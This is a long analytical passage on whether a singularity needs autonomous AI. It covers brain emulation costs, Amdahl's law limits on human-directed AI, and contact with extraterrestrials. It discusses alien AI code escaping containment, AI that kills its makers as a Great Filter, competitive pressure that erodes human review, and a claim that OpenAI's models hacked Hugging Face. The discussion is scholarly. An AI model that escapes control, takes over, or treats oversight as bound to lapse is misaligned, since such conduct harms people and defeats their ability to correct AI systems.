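Researchers have mapped only small samples of larger brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest human sample, about a cubic millimetre, is 0.00007% of a brain. People had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The largest mouse sample is also a cubic millimetre and contains about 120,000 neurons.

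The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen quickly, from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are harder to trace. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Paying people to check the traced neurons would cost another $7–21 billion, more than 95% of the total.

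AI is now reducing that human share. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest tracing software makes so many fewer errors that checking costs about as much as imaging, at least for samples of a cubic millimetre. So emulation already depends on AI, though not on autonomous AI. People still do a lot of the work, and Januszewski and Jain write that checking and labelling a single fly brain takes years of human effort.

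Even perfect software would not remove the physical work of scanning a brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that someone or something has to preserve, slice, stain and photograph the tissue. The chemical steps alone take several weeks, and the other steps can go faster only with more equipment. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain, based on the sizes given in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). The Wellcome estimate for a mouse brain comes to 100 microscope-years, so a human brain would need about 300,000 with the same equipment.

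A model also needs more than wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time. The closest attempt covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, and most such recordings are too slow to catch every signal. Recording a whole human brain in this detail may never be practical, so researchers would have to infer each neuron's behaviour from its wiring and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably.

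Computing power is a smaller problem. If a human neuron needed 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, the figure Zanichelli and colleagues use for a mouse neuron, a whole human brain would fit in the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 leading AI chips. Large AI data centres already have many more, although making the connections between chips fast enough would be difficult.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* suggests that faithful models of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. That would be a great scientific achievement, but an emulation of a brain that small, such as a fruit fly's, could not improve computer design. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. It says they would be most valuable if a global ban on advanced AI gave emulation time to mature,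 and that such a ban is unlikely.

### The global brain

The network route needs no surgery or new biology. In 1993 Vinge thought the internet was advancing faster than any other form of intelligence amplification. In his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he was still asking what would happen if the internet attained life and intelligence.

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thinks superhuman intelligence can arise only in a network, and he expects it to come from the Global Brain, his name for a self-organising network of people, computers and other technology. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, he argues that intelligence depends on a constant, rich exchange with the outside world through the senses and movement. A program improving itself in isolation would lack this exchange, so it could not rapidly outpace humanity. His *Promises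 and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (2013) describes the Global Brain's intelligence as belonging to everyone and everything the internet connects, rather than to one AI system.

A network of this kind could improve itself if better ways of sharing ideas helped people invent still better ones. Each round of improvement could be short, since a new tool can reach a billion people within months. But the internet has had three decades of enormous growth in which this could have happened, and Nordhaus found no acceleration in American productivity up to just before the AI boom.

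Ramez Naam makes a related objection in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, his debate with the journalist George Dvorsky. He calls corporations "semi-autonomous super-human intelligences" that already work to increase their own abilities, yet they have not gone through a fast takeoff. A large company can do things no individual can, but its members still think and talk at human speed. Heylighen would need a reason to expect a larger network to escape that limit.

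Heylighen's objection to the isolated machine is sound, but it no longer applies to most AI systems. In 2026 they learn from human writing, exchange messages with millions of people and use tools that run experiments. OpenAI's models even hacked Hugging Face. One could describe Anthropic's staff, models and chips as a small network of the kind Heylighen has in mind. But as the models take over more of the work, the network's progress depends more and more on them. If it could keep accelerating after the people left, it would be autonomous AI.

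### How fast could AI go under human direction?

Autonomous AI would also be unnecessary if AI that works for people were enough for a singularity. People would then choose the goals, interpret the results and approve each important step, and the time they took would limit the pace of progress.

As in Thorstad's ten-hour job, if people must do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole can go at most ten times faster. More generally, if *h* is the share of the work that people must do, and machines do the rest *m* times faster, then

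speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*m*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share that people must do | Machines 10 times faster | Machines 100 times faster | Infinitely fast machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Progress could still speed up a lot within these limits. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled while AI was mostly assisting people, and under the formula the pace can double even if people still do almost half the work. At ten times the old pace, a century of progress would take a decade. Many people would call that a singularity if it applied to technology as a whole. But as long as the human share stays at 10%, the pace cannot keep rising, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

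The result changes if people need a fixed amount of time for each round of improvement, rather than doing a fixed share of the work. In Yudkowsky's example from 1996, the doublings took 24 months, 12, 6, 3 and so on, and growth reached infinity after four years. If people need an extra month to review each doubling, the doublings take 25 months, 13, 7, 4 and so on, and never less than one month. This delay keeps growth finite at every date but doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. The first ten doublings still take just under five years, and after that the machines improve about 4,000-fold every year.

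People probably couldn't review the work meaningfully at that pace. If the amount to check doubled every month, reviewers who could read all of it at first could read only about one part in 4,000 a year later. They would have to rely on small samples or on summaries written by other AI systems. Hiring more reviewers would help with separate projects, but not when each decision has to wait for the one before. People would formally remain in charge, but AI would make nearly all the decisions and so be autonomous in practice.

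Competition also favours giving machines more autonomy. Vinge argued that any rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would also make it clearly less able than machines without them. By the formula, a company that keeps 10% of the work for people can go at most 10 times faster, while a rival that keeps 1% can go up to 100 times faster. A mind that thinks a million times faster than its masters, an example Vinge used, would wait the equivalent of about 2,700 years for a review that took people one day.

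A superintelligence may also need people to build its hardware. *Could the Singularity Happen Without Human Intervention?*, an essay from the technology think tank IEET, argues that it could improve its own software but not its hardware, unless people helped or it had very capable robots. Without new hardware, its self-improvement would eventually reach a limit. This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because chip companies would gladly build whatever design they expected to be most profitable. But relying on them would slow each round of improvement to the speed of manufacturing and give people a chance to refuse.

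Vinge described what might happen if people never managed to automate the design work that further progress in computing required. Computers would become very powerful, then stop improving. He thought people would probably remember the period as a golden age and as the end of progress.

### Which routes are independent of AI?

Genetic selection comes closest to a route to the singularity without autonomous AI. It would continue if all AI research stopped tomorrow, although Vinge remarks that even the biological route depends indirectly on better computer hardware. It is also the slowest route, and the only one with a basic delay that no amount of intelligence seems likely to remove, since children take time to grow up.

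The other routes depend on AI in practice. Brain mapping relies on AI to trace neurons, and a finished emulation would be a machine mind, which Chalmers counts as AI. An implant would make someone superintelligent only if the connected computer did much of the thinking. A global network of people had little visible effect on the pace of progress before AI was added. AI under human direction could bring enormous change without being autonomous, but progress could exceed a fixed multiple of its old pace only if people did a smaller and smaller share of the work.

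Autonomous AI is therefore not strictly necessary for a singularity. The claim that a singularity will happen only if autonomous AI arrives is much easier to defend as a forecast for this century, because the biological route is so slow that it could come first only if AI stalled, or governments stopped it, for a very long time. A fifty-year ban would leave time for about two generations of selected children.

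## Could contact with extraterrestrials bring one about?

A signal from another civilisation could arrive tomorrow or never, regardless of human research, AI progress or the time children take to grow up. Kellermann (2023) reports in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations* that more than sixty years of searching have produced no detections. Nobody has confirmed any claim of contact made in 2025 or 2026.

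The strictest form of the view that a singularity depends on contact is that progress will level off, and that a singularity will come only if contact with extraterrestrials changes this. Nobody seems to have defended this view at length, so anyone who wants to test it has to piece the argument together from theories about the limits of science and studies of what contact might be like.

### Why progress might need a push from outside

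The Russian physicist Alexander Panov offers the nearest thing to a theory of levelling-off. His *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations* (2015) lists 19 turning points in the history of life, including the rise of mammals, the start of farming and the spread of computers from about 1950. As with Modis's milestones, the gaps between them keep shrinking, and on this pattern they should reach zero around 2004, give or take 15 years. Panov thinks this pattern, which has held for four billion years, has to give way to a different one during the first half of this century, not that progress will become infinite. He calls that period of crisis the "singularity".

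Part of the crisis is in science, where the numbers of scientists, publications and discoveries were doubling every 10 to 15 years. Such growth cannot go on for long. If one person in a thousand did research and the number doubled every 15 years, everyone on Earth would be a scientist after 150 years. In 1963 the novelist Stanisław Lem predicted that the growth would end between 1990 and 2030. Panov thinks Lem was broadly right. He points out that in 1993 the United States abandoned a giant particle accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, which he takes as a sign that money is already running short. He expects that, at best, spending on science will hold steady while each new result costs more than the last, so discoveries will gradually become rarer.

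Panov thinks some other way of gaining knowledge may then take over from science. He also expects civilisations that survive this crisis to be keen to communicate, and he regards them as possible partners for humanity. It is a short step from there to the idea that their knowledge could restart progress on Earth. The full argument would run as follows:

1. Human research will level off.
2. Nothing on Earth, including AI, will restart it.
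3. Other civilisations know far more than humans do.
4. Contact would pass on enough of that knowledge, quickly enough, to transform human affairs.

Any extraterrestrial civilisation we meet would probably know more than we do. People have had radio for only about a century, so we are very unlikely to meet a civilisation that has only just acquired it. *SETI in 2020* (2021), a review of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), cites a calculation by David Kipping and colleagues that supports this expectation even if most technological species die out quickly.

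But this is hard to reconcile with the claim that human progress will level off. If humans are about to slow down because there is little left to discover, older civilisations would have run out of discoveries too and would have little to teach. Panov's reason for expecting a slowdown avoids this problem. If discoveries become expensive but never run out, a civilisation can keep making them slowly and be far ahead of humans after a million years.

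The claim that nothing on Earth will restart progress has become harder to defend since METR found that the pace of Anthropic's research had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI. The rest of the argument depends on what contact with extraterrestrials would provide.

### Bare detection

*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) sorts more than twenty possible outcomes of contact into helpful, neutral and harmful. In the helpful scenarios, aliens discuss mathematics, explain how to avoid disasters or solve problems such as hunger and disease. In the neutral ones, they hide from us, live too far away or broadcast nothing of interest. The harmful ones include deliberate attack, accidental infection and the escape of an alien AI that its makers cannot control. The paper gives no probabilities and warns that a long list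 of harmful scenarios does not make harm likely.

Few of these outcomes would be a singularity. An alien conquest would end human affairs as we know them, as would a large asteroid strike, but neither requires human technology to advance.

In the simplest form of contact, we learn only that aliens exist. Baum and colleagues expect this to be good for humanity on balance, because it would answer an old and important question. They compare it to the Copernican revolution, which changed how people thought without radically changing international politics. The discovery might also cause quarrels over how to interpret it and whether to reply.

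People might not agree on when contact had happened. In April 1965 the Soviet news agency TASS reported an artificial signal from a radio source called CTA 102, and The New York Times ran two front-page stories and an editorial. The source turned out to be the core of a distant galaxy. Astronomers now also search for industrial gases in a planet's atmosphere or waste heat from alien industry, and such evidence would probably remain ambiguous for years.

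A detection could still help technology a little. If astronomers saw an alien machine doing something that physicists had thought impossible, governments would have a reason to fund research into it. In the early 1990s, NASA workshops concluded that public interest in a detection would prompt new technological advances. Such advances would be a normal response to an exciting discovery, without the runaway growth or superhuman minds that believers describe.

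### A message people could use

A message full of science would offer more, but conversation would be slow. A question to a civilisation 100 light years away would take 100 years to arrive, and the answer would take another 100 to come back. Ten questions, each depending on the last answer, would take 2,000 years. Even at the distance of the nearest star, each exchange would take more than eight years.

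Aliens could avoid the delay by sending everything at once. Our radio signals have been travelling for only about a century, so a civilisation more than about 50 light years away has not had time to hear them and send back a message written for us. A message from farther off would probably be a general broadcast, which its senders might have designed for anyone to understand.

The amount of knowledge such a message could contain depends on the strength of the signal. A year of listening at one bit a second would yield about four megabytes, the plain text of a few long novels. A year at a million bits a second would yield the text of several million such novels.

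People would also have to understand an alien message. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a short picture message towards a distant star cluster, and it is now generally considered too obscure even for other humans. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017) describes a public attempt to decode a pretend alien message. It mentions that an electronics engineer decoded an earlier message by the astronomer Frank Drake after seeing it in a magazine for amateur code crackers. Such successes are encouraging but weak evidence, since humans wrote the messages. A properly blind test would need two civilisations that had developed astronomy separately.

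The senders of a message might also deliberately leave out useful information. *Counting on Beauty* (2008) suggests that they would give young civilisations very little science and technology, for fear of helping them destroy themselves.

### Who would own the knowledge?

In 2020 Kenneth Wisian and John Traphagan argued that governments might fight over a message from extraterrestrials, because even apparently trivial alien science might let one country dominate the world. Only about a dozen telescopes could send and receive the signals, so a government might try to seize control of them. Even a mistaken belief that a rival was about to do so could start a war. Wisian and Traphagan therefore recommended that radio observatories adopt security like that of nuclear power stations. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) sets out this argument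 in order to criticise it.

Wright and colleagues reply that a monopoly would be very hard to keep. A general-purpose radio telescope is expensive because it can point almost anywhere and listen on many frequencies. Once astronomers had published a signal's position and frequency, anyone could build a simpler receiver for tens of thousands to a few million dollars. A government that tried to control a conversation would have to wait years or decades for an answer, which would give its rivals time to build transmitters. They also think a country might gain more from the prestige of announcing the discovery than from hiding it.

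For the question of a singularity, Wright and colleagues' more important objection is that knowledge far beyond ours would be hard to use. Medieval scholars with a translated textbook on nuclear weapons could have done nothing with it, because they had no nuclear physics, modern engineering or suitable industry. A country advanced enough to use an alien discovery quickly would probably have rivals nearly as advanced, so its lead would not last. Wright and colleagues also distinguish hastening a breakthrough from causing one suddenly. An alien hint might bring a technology within a few centuries instead of a thousand years, which would be a huge gain but nothing like a singularity.

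The medieval example is persuasive about a single advanced design, but less so about other things a message might contain. The same scholars could have followed advice to boil drinking water and keep sewage away from wells. Whether people can use new knowledge depends on how many intermediate steps they are missing. A recipe for a better battery material might need only a few months of laboratory work, while a starship engine might depend on a hundred industries that do not yet exist. A sender could also provide a whole course, beginning with things we already know. Wright and colleagues accept that fusion power and advanced AI may be exceptions to their argument, because people already know enough about both to use outside help.

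They list nine conditions that contact would have to meet for Wisian and Traphagan's fear to be realistic. If each condition independently had an even chance, all nine would hold in only one case in 512. But some conditions, such as the signal being too weak for small telescopes, matter only for a monopoly. A singularity could follow from a strong signal that the whole world could read, though the message would still have to be intelligible, rich in information, powerful in its applications and close enough to existing science for people to use.

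### A gift is not a feedback loop

Even a message that met all these requirements might not cause runaway progress. If alien knowledge made an economy that grows at 2% a year ten times as productive overnight, people would gain about 116 years of progress at once. But the number of human researchers would be the same, so they would be unlikely to improve technology any faster than before. They might even do so more slowly, because the message would already have included many of the easier discoveries.

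A message about how to do research might be more valuable in the long run, because it could raise the growth rate. Growth would still be exponential, however. For the growth rate to keep rising, the message would have to restore the old feedback loop by giving people a way to turn output into researchers.

The table compares these cases for an economy that starts at 1. In the last row, the growth rate doubles each time the economy doubles, as in the earlier example of machines that take over all research.

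| What the message provides | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful: growth stays at 2% | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Results: a tenfold jump, then 2% growth | 27 | 72 |
| Better methods: growth rises to 4% and stays there | 7.1 | 51 |
| A way to turn output into researchers | 3.6 | No finite value |

After fifty years, the economy with the feedback loop would be smaller than the other two that had received useful messages, but it would be the only one heading for an explosion. A gift of results would look far more dramatic at first. Someone who thinks a sudden break in history is enough for a singularity might count the gift as one, at least if people could absorb 116 years of progress in much less time, but someone who requires continuing acceleration or superintelligence would not.

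### A message that contains an AI

A message could most obviously turn output into researchers by including an AI. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, imagine a message offering a galactic library in the form of an AI that learns the reader's language and answers questions. People could then talk to it on Earth, without waiting centuries for each reply.

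In *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, Turchin traces the idea to Fred Hoyle's story *A for Andromeda*, in which aliens attack Earth by radio signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec also wrote about the danger in the 1980s. In *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, Charbonneau (2024) records that scientists at the first US–Soviet conference on SETI, in 1971, were already debating whether AI might transform or destroy the world.

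In *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, Turchin considers a signal that describes a computer and a program to run on it. If people built the computer, they would have an AI that could learn and improve itself. He argues that dangerous signals might be more common than harmless ones. One possible reason is that a program would spread from star to star if it made its recipients broadcast copies, while a friendly greeting would not. But he does not propose a ban on SETI or regard disaster as inevitable, and he thinks a signal might even save humanity.

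Hippke and Learned argue that nobody could make a complex message safe with certainty, because people would need a computer to read it and even the instructions for unpacking it would be a kind of program. They add that if an isolated AI has any chance of getting out in a given period, it will get out eventually. This is true only if the experiment goes on indefinitely and the chance does not shrink. With a 1% risk each year, the chance of escape is about 10% over ten years and 63% over a hundred, so a short experiment would be much safer than a long one. Hippke and Learned claim only that it would not be completely safe. They still consider the risk very small and the possible benefit very large, and strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives.

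*The Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI* (2018) lists the conditions for such an attack to work, including that aliens exist, that AI is possible, and that a program small enough to send could grow into a powerful one. Size matters because the signal would be slow. A one-gigabyte program would take about 250 years to receive at one bit a second, or three months at a thousand bits a second.

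An alien AI that improved itself could produce acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence together. But this would still be the AI route to a singularity, even though the software came from another star. The alien AI would face the same limits on chips, experiments and ideas as an AI built on Earth, although it might arrive with many of the problems already solved. Anyone who thinks a self-improving machine is impossible has to reject the alien version too.

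In the earlier probability example, the small contribution from contact covered only futures without human-level AI, so it excluded alien AI. Alien AI would be another way for AI to arrive, and it could reach a world where AI research had stalled or governments had banned it. A singularity caused by alien AI would refute the claim that one will come only if *people* invent autonomous AI, but not the claim that a singularity needs autonomous AI.

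### Objects, probes and visitors

An alien object in the solar system would also remove the delay. Kellermann describes how the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested in 1960 that civilisations might send probes to other stars instead of signalling from home. A probe near the Moon could answer a question in under three seconds. *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology* (2019) proposes looking at the Lagrangian points, where the gravity of two bodies, such as the Earth and the Moon, lets an object hold its position with little fuel. Earlier searches of the solar system for alien objects found none.

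A broken probe might teach us little. An engineer in 1900 with a modern computer chip could have worked out that it was mostly silicon, but no microscope of the time could have shown its smallest parts, and no factory could have copied them. She would have learned that such a device was possible, but not how to make one. A working probe could explain itself if its makers had designed it to, which would give it the advantages of both a library and a teacher.

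An extraterrestrial visitor would probably be an AI. Svozil (2019), in *Theology and Metaphysics in Sombre, Scientific Times*, expects alien craft to carry machine intelligence, because a civilisation is likely to develop that before it can travel between stars. AI will also far surpass organic brains, according to an essay in Scientific American. If these writers are right, nearly every close encounter would be with AI. Contact could then cause a singularity without AI mainly through a one-way message full of knowledge, the form of contact that most clearly lacks a feedback loop.

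If extraterrestrials visited Earth, they would decide what happened. Baum and colleagues think a civilisation able to cross interstellar space could destroy ours or solve many of its problems, depending on what it wanted. Svozil doubts that such a civilisation would bother to conquer Earth, since robots could do any work better than human labourers and uninhabited planets have plenty of raw materials. He worries more that open contact with a superior civilisation would dissolve people's values and beliefs. A visit could therefore cause a sharp break in human history even if the visitors shared no technology and human progress did not speed up.

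| Form of contact | What humans would gain | How soon | Acceleration | Discontinuity | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare detection | Knowledge that others exist | At once, or after years of dispute | Little | In beliefs only | No |
| Message with knowledge | Facts, designs or methods | Years to generations to absorb; 200 years per exchange at 100 light years | Probably a single jump | Possibly | No |
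| Message with an AI | A powerful adviser, or a rival | Once people receive and run it | Yes, if it keeps improving | Yes | Probably |
| Broken object | Clues and materials | Decades or longer | Little | Unlikely | No |
| Working probe | A conversation without delay | At once, if it cooperates | Depends on what it shares | Likely | Probably, in the probe |
| Visit | Help, harm or neither | At once | Depends on what the visitors share | Yes | Probably, among the visitors |

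### Two encounters on Earth

People often predict the effects of contact from meetings between human societies. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that a visit from aliens might go as badly for us as Columbus's landing did for Native Americans. The scientists at the NASA workshops were more careful, noting in their report that many human encounters had benefited both sides and that none was exactly like the detection of an alien civilisation. We can still study how contact between societies helped or harmed people and ask whether contact with aliens could do the same.

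When Columbus reached the Caribbean island of Hispaniola in 1492, its Taíno population was somewhere between about a hundred thousand and more than a million, according to various estimates. The Spanish counted fewer than 30,000 in 1514, and only a few hundred remained by the middle of the century. Most died from forced labour, violence, hunger and disease. All of these required Europeans to be there in person, so Hispaniola is a reasonable warning about a visit from extraterrestrials but a poor guide to the effects of a radio message. Even for a visit, the comparison is uncertain. Baum and colleagues note that an alien disease might be devastating because nobody would have immunity, or harmless because it had evolved to infect very different bodies.

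Baum and colleagues suggest that people might become so demoralised by a superior culture that their own society collapses, even if the aliens are friendly. Radio contact could be enough to cause this. The Taíno case cannot show how likely such a collapse is, because the effects of demoralisation cannot be separated from those of conquest.

Japan is the best-known example of a country catching up rapidly. Around 1850, engineers in the domain of Saga used a Dutch book to build a furnace for casting iron cannon, and succeeded after many failures. American warships arrived in 1853 and forced Japan to open its ports. The government that took power in 1868 hired foreign experts, sent students abroad and bought foreign machines. Japan opened its first railway in 1872 and defeated Russia in a major war in 1905.

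The Saga furnace shows that people can learn an advanced technology from a book, as Wisian and Traphagan's argument requires. But Japan already had skilled metalworkers and scholars who read Dutch, and the technology in the book was only decades ahead of Japan's. The later and much faster changes relied on teachers and machines that no radio message could deliver. They also relied on teachers and students sharing the same human senses and needs. An alien civilisation might be a million years ahead of us and share none of our senses or needs.

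Japan's later growth is a good test of whether borrowed knowledge leads to runaway progress. Between 1950 and 1973, while Japanese companies were adopting and improving foreign methods, income per person grew by about 8% a year. Growth slowed as Japan approached the income of the richest countries, and since the early 1990s it has averaged about 1%. Borrowing had let Japan catch up quickly with what others already knew, but after that it depended on new discoveries, which it made at much the same pace as everyone else.

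## Does the silence of the sky count against a singularity?

A civilisation a million years ahead of ours might have had time to spread across much of the Galaxy, yet astronomers have found no sign of one. This could be evidence that singularities do not happen. The argument starts from three premises:

1. Technological civilisations are common.
2. Most of them eventually pass through a singularity.
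3. At least a few of those then spread, or build on such a scale, that we would notice.

Nobody has noticed anything, so at least one premise is false. A sceptic about the singularity rejects the second, but the first or the third could be false instead.

At Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where are they?" The *Fermi question* is why we see no other civilisations when they could have arisen around so many stars. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) gave that name to whatever stops nearly all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads among the stars. He listed nine steps, from a suitable star system through the first reproducing molecules, complex cells and tool-using animals to humanity today, and then colonisation. At least one step must be extremely improbable. We have been very lucky if that step is behind us, but if it is ahead, something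 stops almost every civilisation that gets as far as we have.

### Why we might expect to see something

Machines would make spreading through the Galaxy much easier, because they need no food or air and can wait for thousands of years. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Its energy of motion would be 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about what a large power station produces in half a day. The probe could cross the Galaxy in roughly 10 million years, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. If each probe built two or three more from local materials, they could number in the millions within a few million years.

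Hanson argues that such a civilisation would be easy to detect. It would spread even if only a few of its members wanted to leave, and the groups that used the most resources would outnumber those that held back. They would also change the places they settled, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors. But Jupiter is still intact, and ordinary physics explains the stars and galaxies we see.

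Searches for energy use on the scale of whole galaxies are less conclusive. One survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. A civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's starlight could have escaped notice.

The forum post *The Great Filter is early or AI is hard* (2014) applies this reasoning to AI, concluding that either civilisations like ours are very rare or AI is hard to build. If such civilisations were common, and AI were easy to build and could easily colonise the universe, someone else's AI would already have spread.

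### Perhaps we are first

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil concluded that humanity is probably ahead of any other civilisation. He expected a civilisation to spread at close to the speed of light soon after its singularity, so he took the silence of the sky as evidence against the first premise, that other civilisations exist, rather than against a singularity.

Life appeared on Earth fairly soon after the planet cooled, but Hanson shows that this is weak evidence that life starts easily. Suppose someone has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The easiest takes 36 seconds on average, and the three hardest take 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone who tries will fail. When someone does succeed, the three hardest locks take about 12, 14 and 14 minutes on average, because anyone who took much longer ran out of time. The times in a successful attempt are therefore very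 little guide to how hard the hard locks were. Every planet with people on it is a successful attempt, so Earth's history is compatible with life being extraordinarily unlikely.

### Perhaps the machines are hard to see

*Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology* suggests that civilisations past their singularity would be electronic and might prefer cold, dry space to planets. They might communicate by quantum entanglement, a link between distant particles, which we would not detect. On this view, singularities may be common and only the third premise is wrong.

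The proposal has two problems. Physicists know of no way to send a message by entanglement alone, since every known method also requires sending an ordinary signal, such as light. And a civilisation with undetectable messages would still give off heat and use up materials. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) has a similar problem. In its simulations, AI dominates the Milky Way in most cases, and the paper assumes that this AI would ignore biological life or merely study it. That could explain why no one has contacted us, but it doesn't explain why we see no signs of the machines' activity across the galaxy.

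Ivliev describes a more plausible kind of quiet machine. He expects advanced civilisations to send out small probes that carry archives and instruments and stay dormant most of the time. Telescopes that look for the waste heat of whole galaxies would miss them. He is replying to Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that rational AI might see no point in expanding across the Galaxy for prestige. Ivliev agrees about prestige but thinks some civilisations would still want a backup in case of disaster at home, because it would take very few resources. But he doubts that any such probes have reached us. He thinks the simplest explanation is that no old civilisation within reach of us ever developed space industry that AI could run and extend by itself.

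### Perhaps AI destroys civilisations

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes that AI usually ends a civilisation before it can settle other planets. In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) had already raised the possibility. Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within decades, while a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth may take centuries, and he assumes that other civilisations face the same gap. He therefore estimates that a technical civilisation lasts only 100 to 200 years.

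He puts this into the Drake equation, which estimates how many detectable civilisations the Galaxy contains at any one time. It multiplies the rate at which suitable planets form, the chance that each produces a civilisation, and how long a civilisation lasts. With optimistic values for life and intelligence, his version gives

0.1 planets a year × 0.1 × 100 to 200 years = 1 to 2 civilisations

With so few civilisations to find, radio astronomers would probably detect none. If Garrett is right, believers have good reason to expect a singularity but should not look forward to it.

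The main objection is that an AI which killed its makers would still exist. Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, builds on Hanson's remark that a hostile superintelligence "should be visible". Such an AI could spread as well as its makers could have, so its takeover would not explain an empty sky. Lewis concludes that the more someone fears this kind of AI, the more reason they have to think the Great Filter is behind us.

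Garrett explains the silence in only one of his two scenarios. In that one, rival groups use AI as a weapon before it becomes superintelligent, and a nuclear war destroys both people and machines, leaving nothing to spread through space. In the other, a superintelligence kills its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus. Garrett does not explain why the superintelligence would die too, even though he writes that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to exploring space.

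Even the war scenario could explain the silence only if almost no civilisation survived in any form and spread. Garrett's figures imply one new civilisation every hundred years. At that rate, the Galaxy would have produced about 100 million in 10 billion years. If only one in a million survived in some form and spread, there would have been a hundred waves of colonisation.

A commenter under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, the forum version of Lewis's post, suggested that the machines might spread too fast for anyone to see them coming. At 99.9% of the speed of light, they would cross the Galaxy and arrive only 100 years after the light from their departure. Young civilisations would then see an empty sky until shortly before the machines arrived. Another commenter replied that, if this were common, most civilisations with empty skies would have arisen early, before the machines took the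 available planets. Many stars in the Galaxy are billions of years older than the Sun, so this theory does not easily explain why Earth has been left undisturbed for so long.

### Perhaps growth stops everywhere

The answer that most directly supports the sceptics is that progress always follows an S-curve, so no civilisation gets far enough to be visible. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that, unless humanity is unique, some limit must stop it before it grows by another five to seven powers of ten. A commenter on the essay asked why the silence should not mean that humanity *is* unique, at least in the part of the universe we can see.

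The limit would also allow an economy 100,000 times the size of today's, which many people would call a singularity, especially if it arrived quickly. The barrier could equally be distance. If no machine can survive the journey between stars, every civilisation might have a singularity and remain in its own star system.

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, thinks that falling birth rates may end civilisations, and that their machines stop working when their makers die out. He infers from the silence of the sky that machines never become conscious. But machines could spread without being conscious, as bacteria do. At most, he can infer that machines rarely become able to maintain and copy themselves without help.

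### How surprising is an empty galaxy?

All these answers assume that the silence needs a special explanation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that it doesn't, because people expect a crowded galaxy only when they treat guesses as facts.

In their example, a civilisation arises around a star only if nine things all happen, and the best guess for the probability of each is 0.1. Multiplying the guesses gives one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than one in 10⁴³. Now suppose that nobody knows the nine probabilities, and that each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The average of each is still 0.1, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to 21%, because several of the probabilities may be low, which would make their product tiny.

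Our real uncertainty is much greater, above all about how life begins. Sandberg and colleagues allow the rate at which life starts on a suitable planet to vary over hundreds of powers of ten. Their model gives a mean of 27 million civilisations in the Galaxy, but a few very crowded possibilities produce nearly all of that figure, and the median is 0.32. Before accounting for the silence, they find a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

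Someone could dispute the huge range they chose for the origin of life. They also mixed values from dozens of published estimates, which avoids this choice, and still found a 30% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

### What this means for the singularity

A small calculation shows how much the silence should change someone's mind. Suppose we are equally likely to be alone in the Galaxy or to have company, and that, either way, civilisations at our level are equally likely to usually go on to a singularity or not. This gives four equally likely possibilities. Suppose also, for now, that a singularity always leads to visible expansion. The silence then rules out only the possibility that we have company and singularities are usual. Singularities are usual in one of the remaining three, so the probability that they are usual falls from 50% to 33%.

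The result depends on the prior probability that we are alone. The last column of the table assumes a 50% chance that civilisations stay too quiet to notice after a singularity.

| Chance that we are alone, before looking | Chance that singularities are usual, if always visible | If there is an even chance that they are too quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 34% |
| 10% | 9% | 35% |
| 52% | 34% | 43% |
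| 90% | 47% | 49% |

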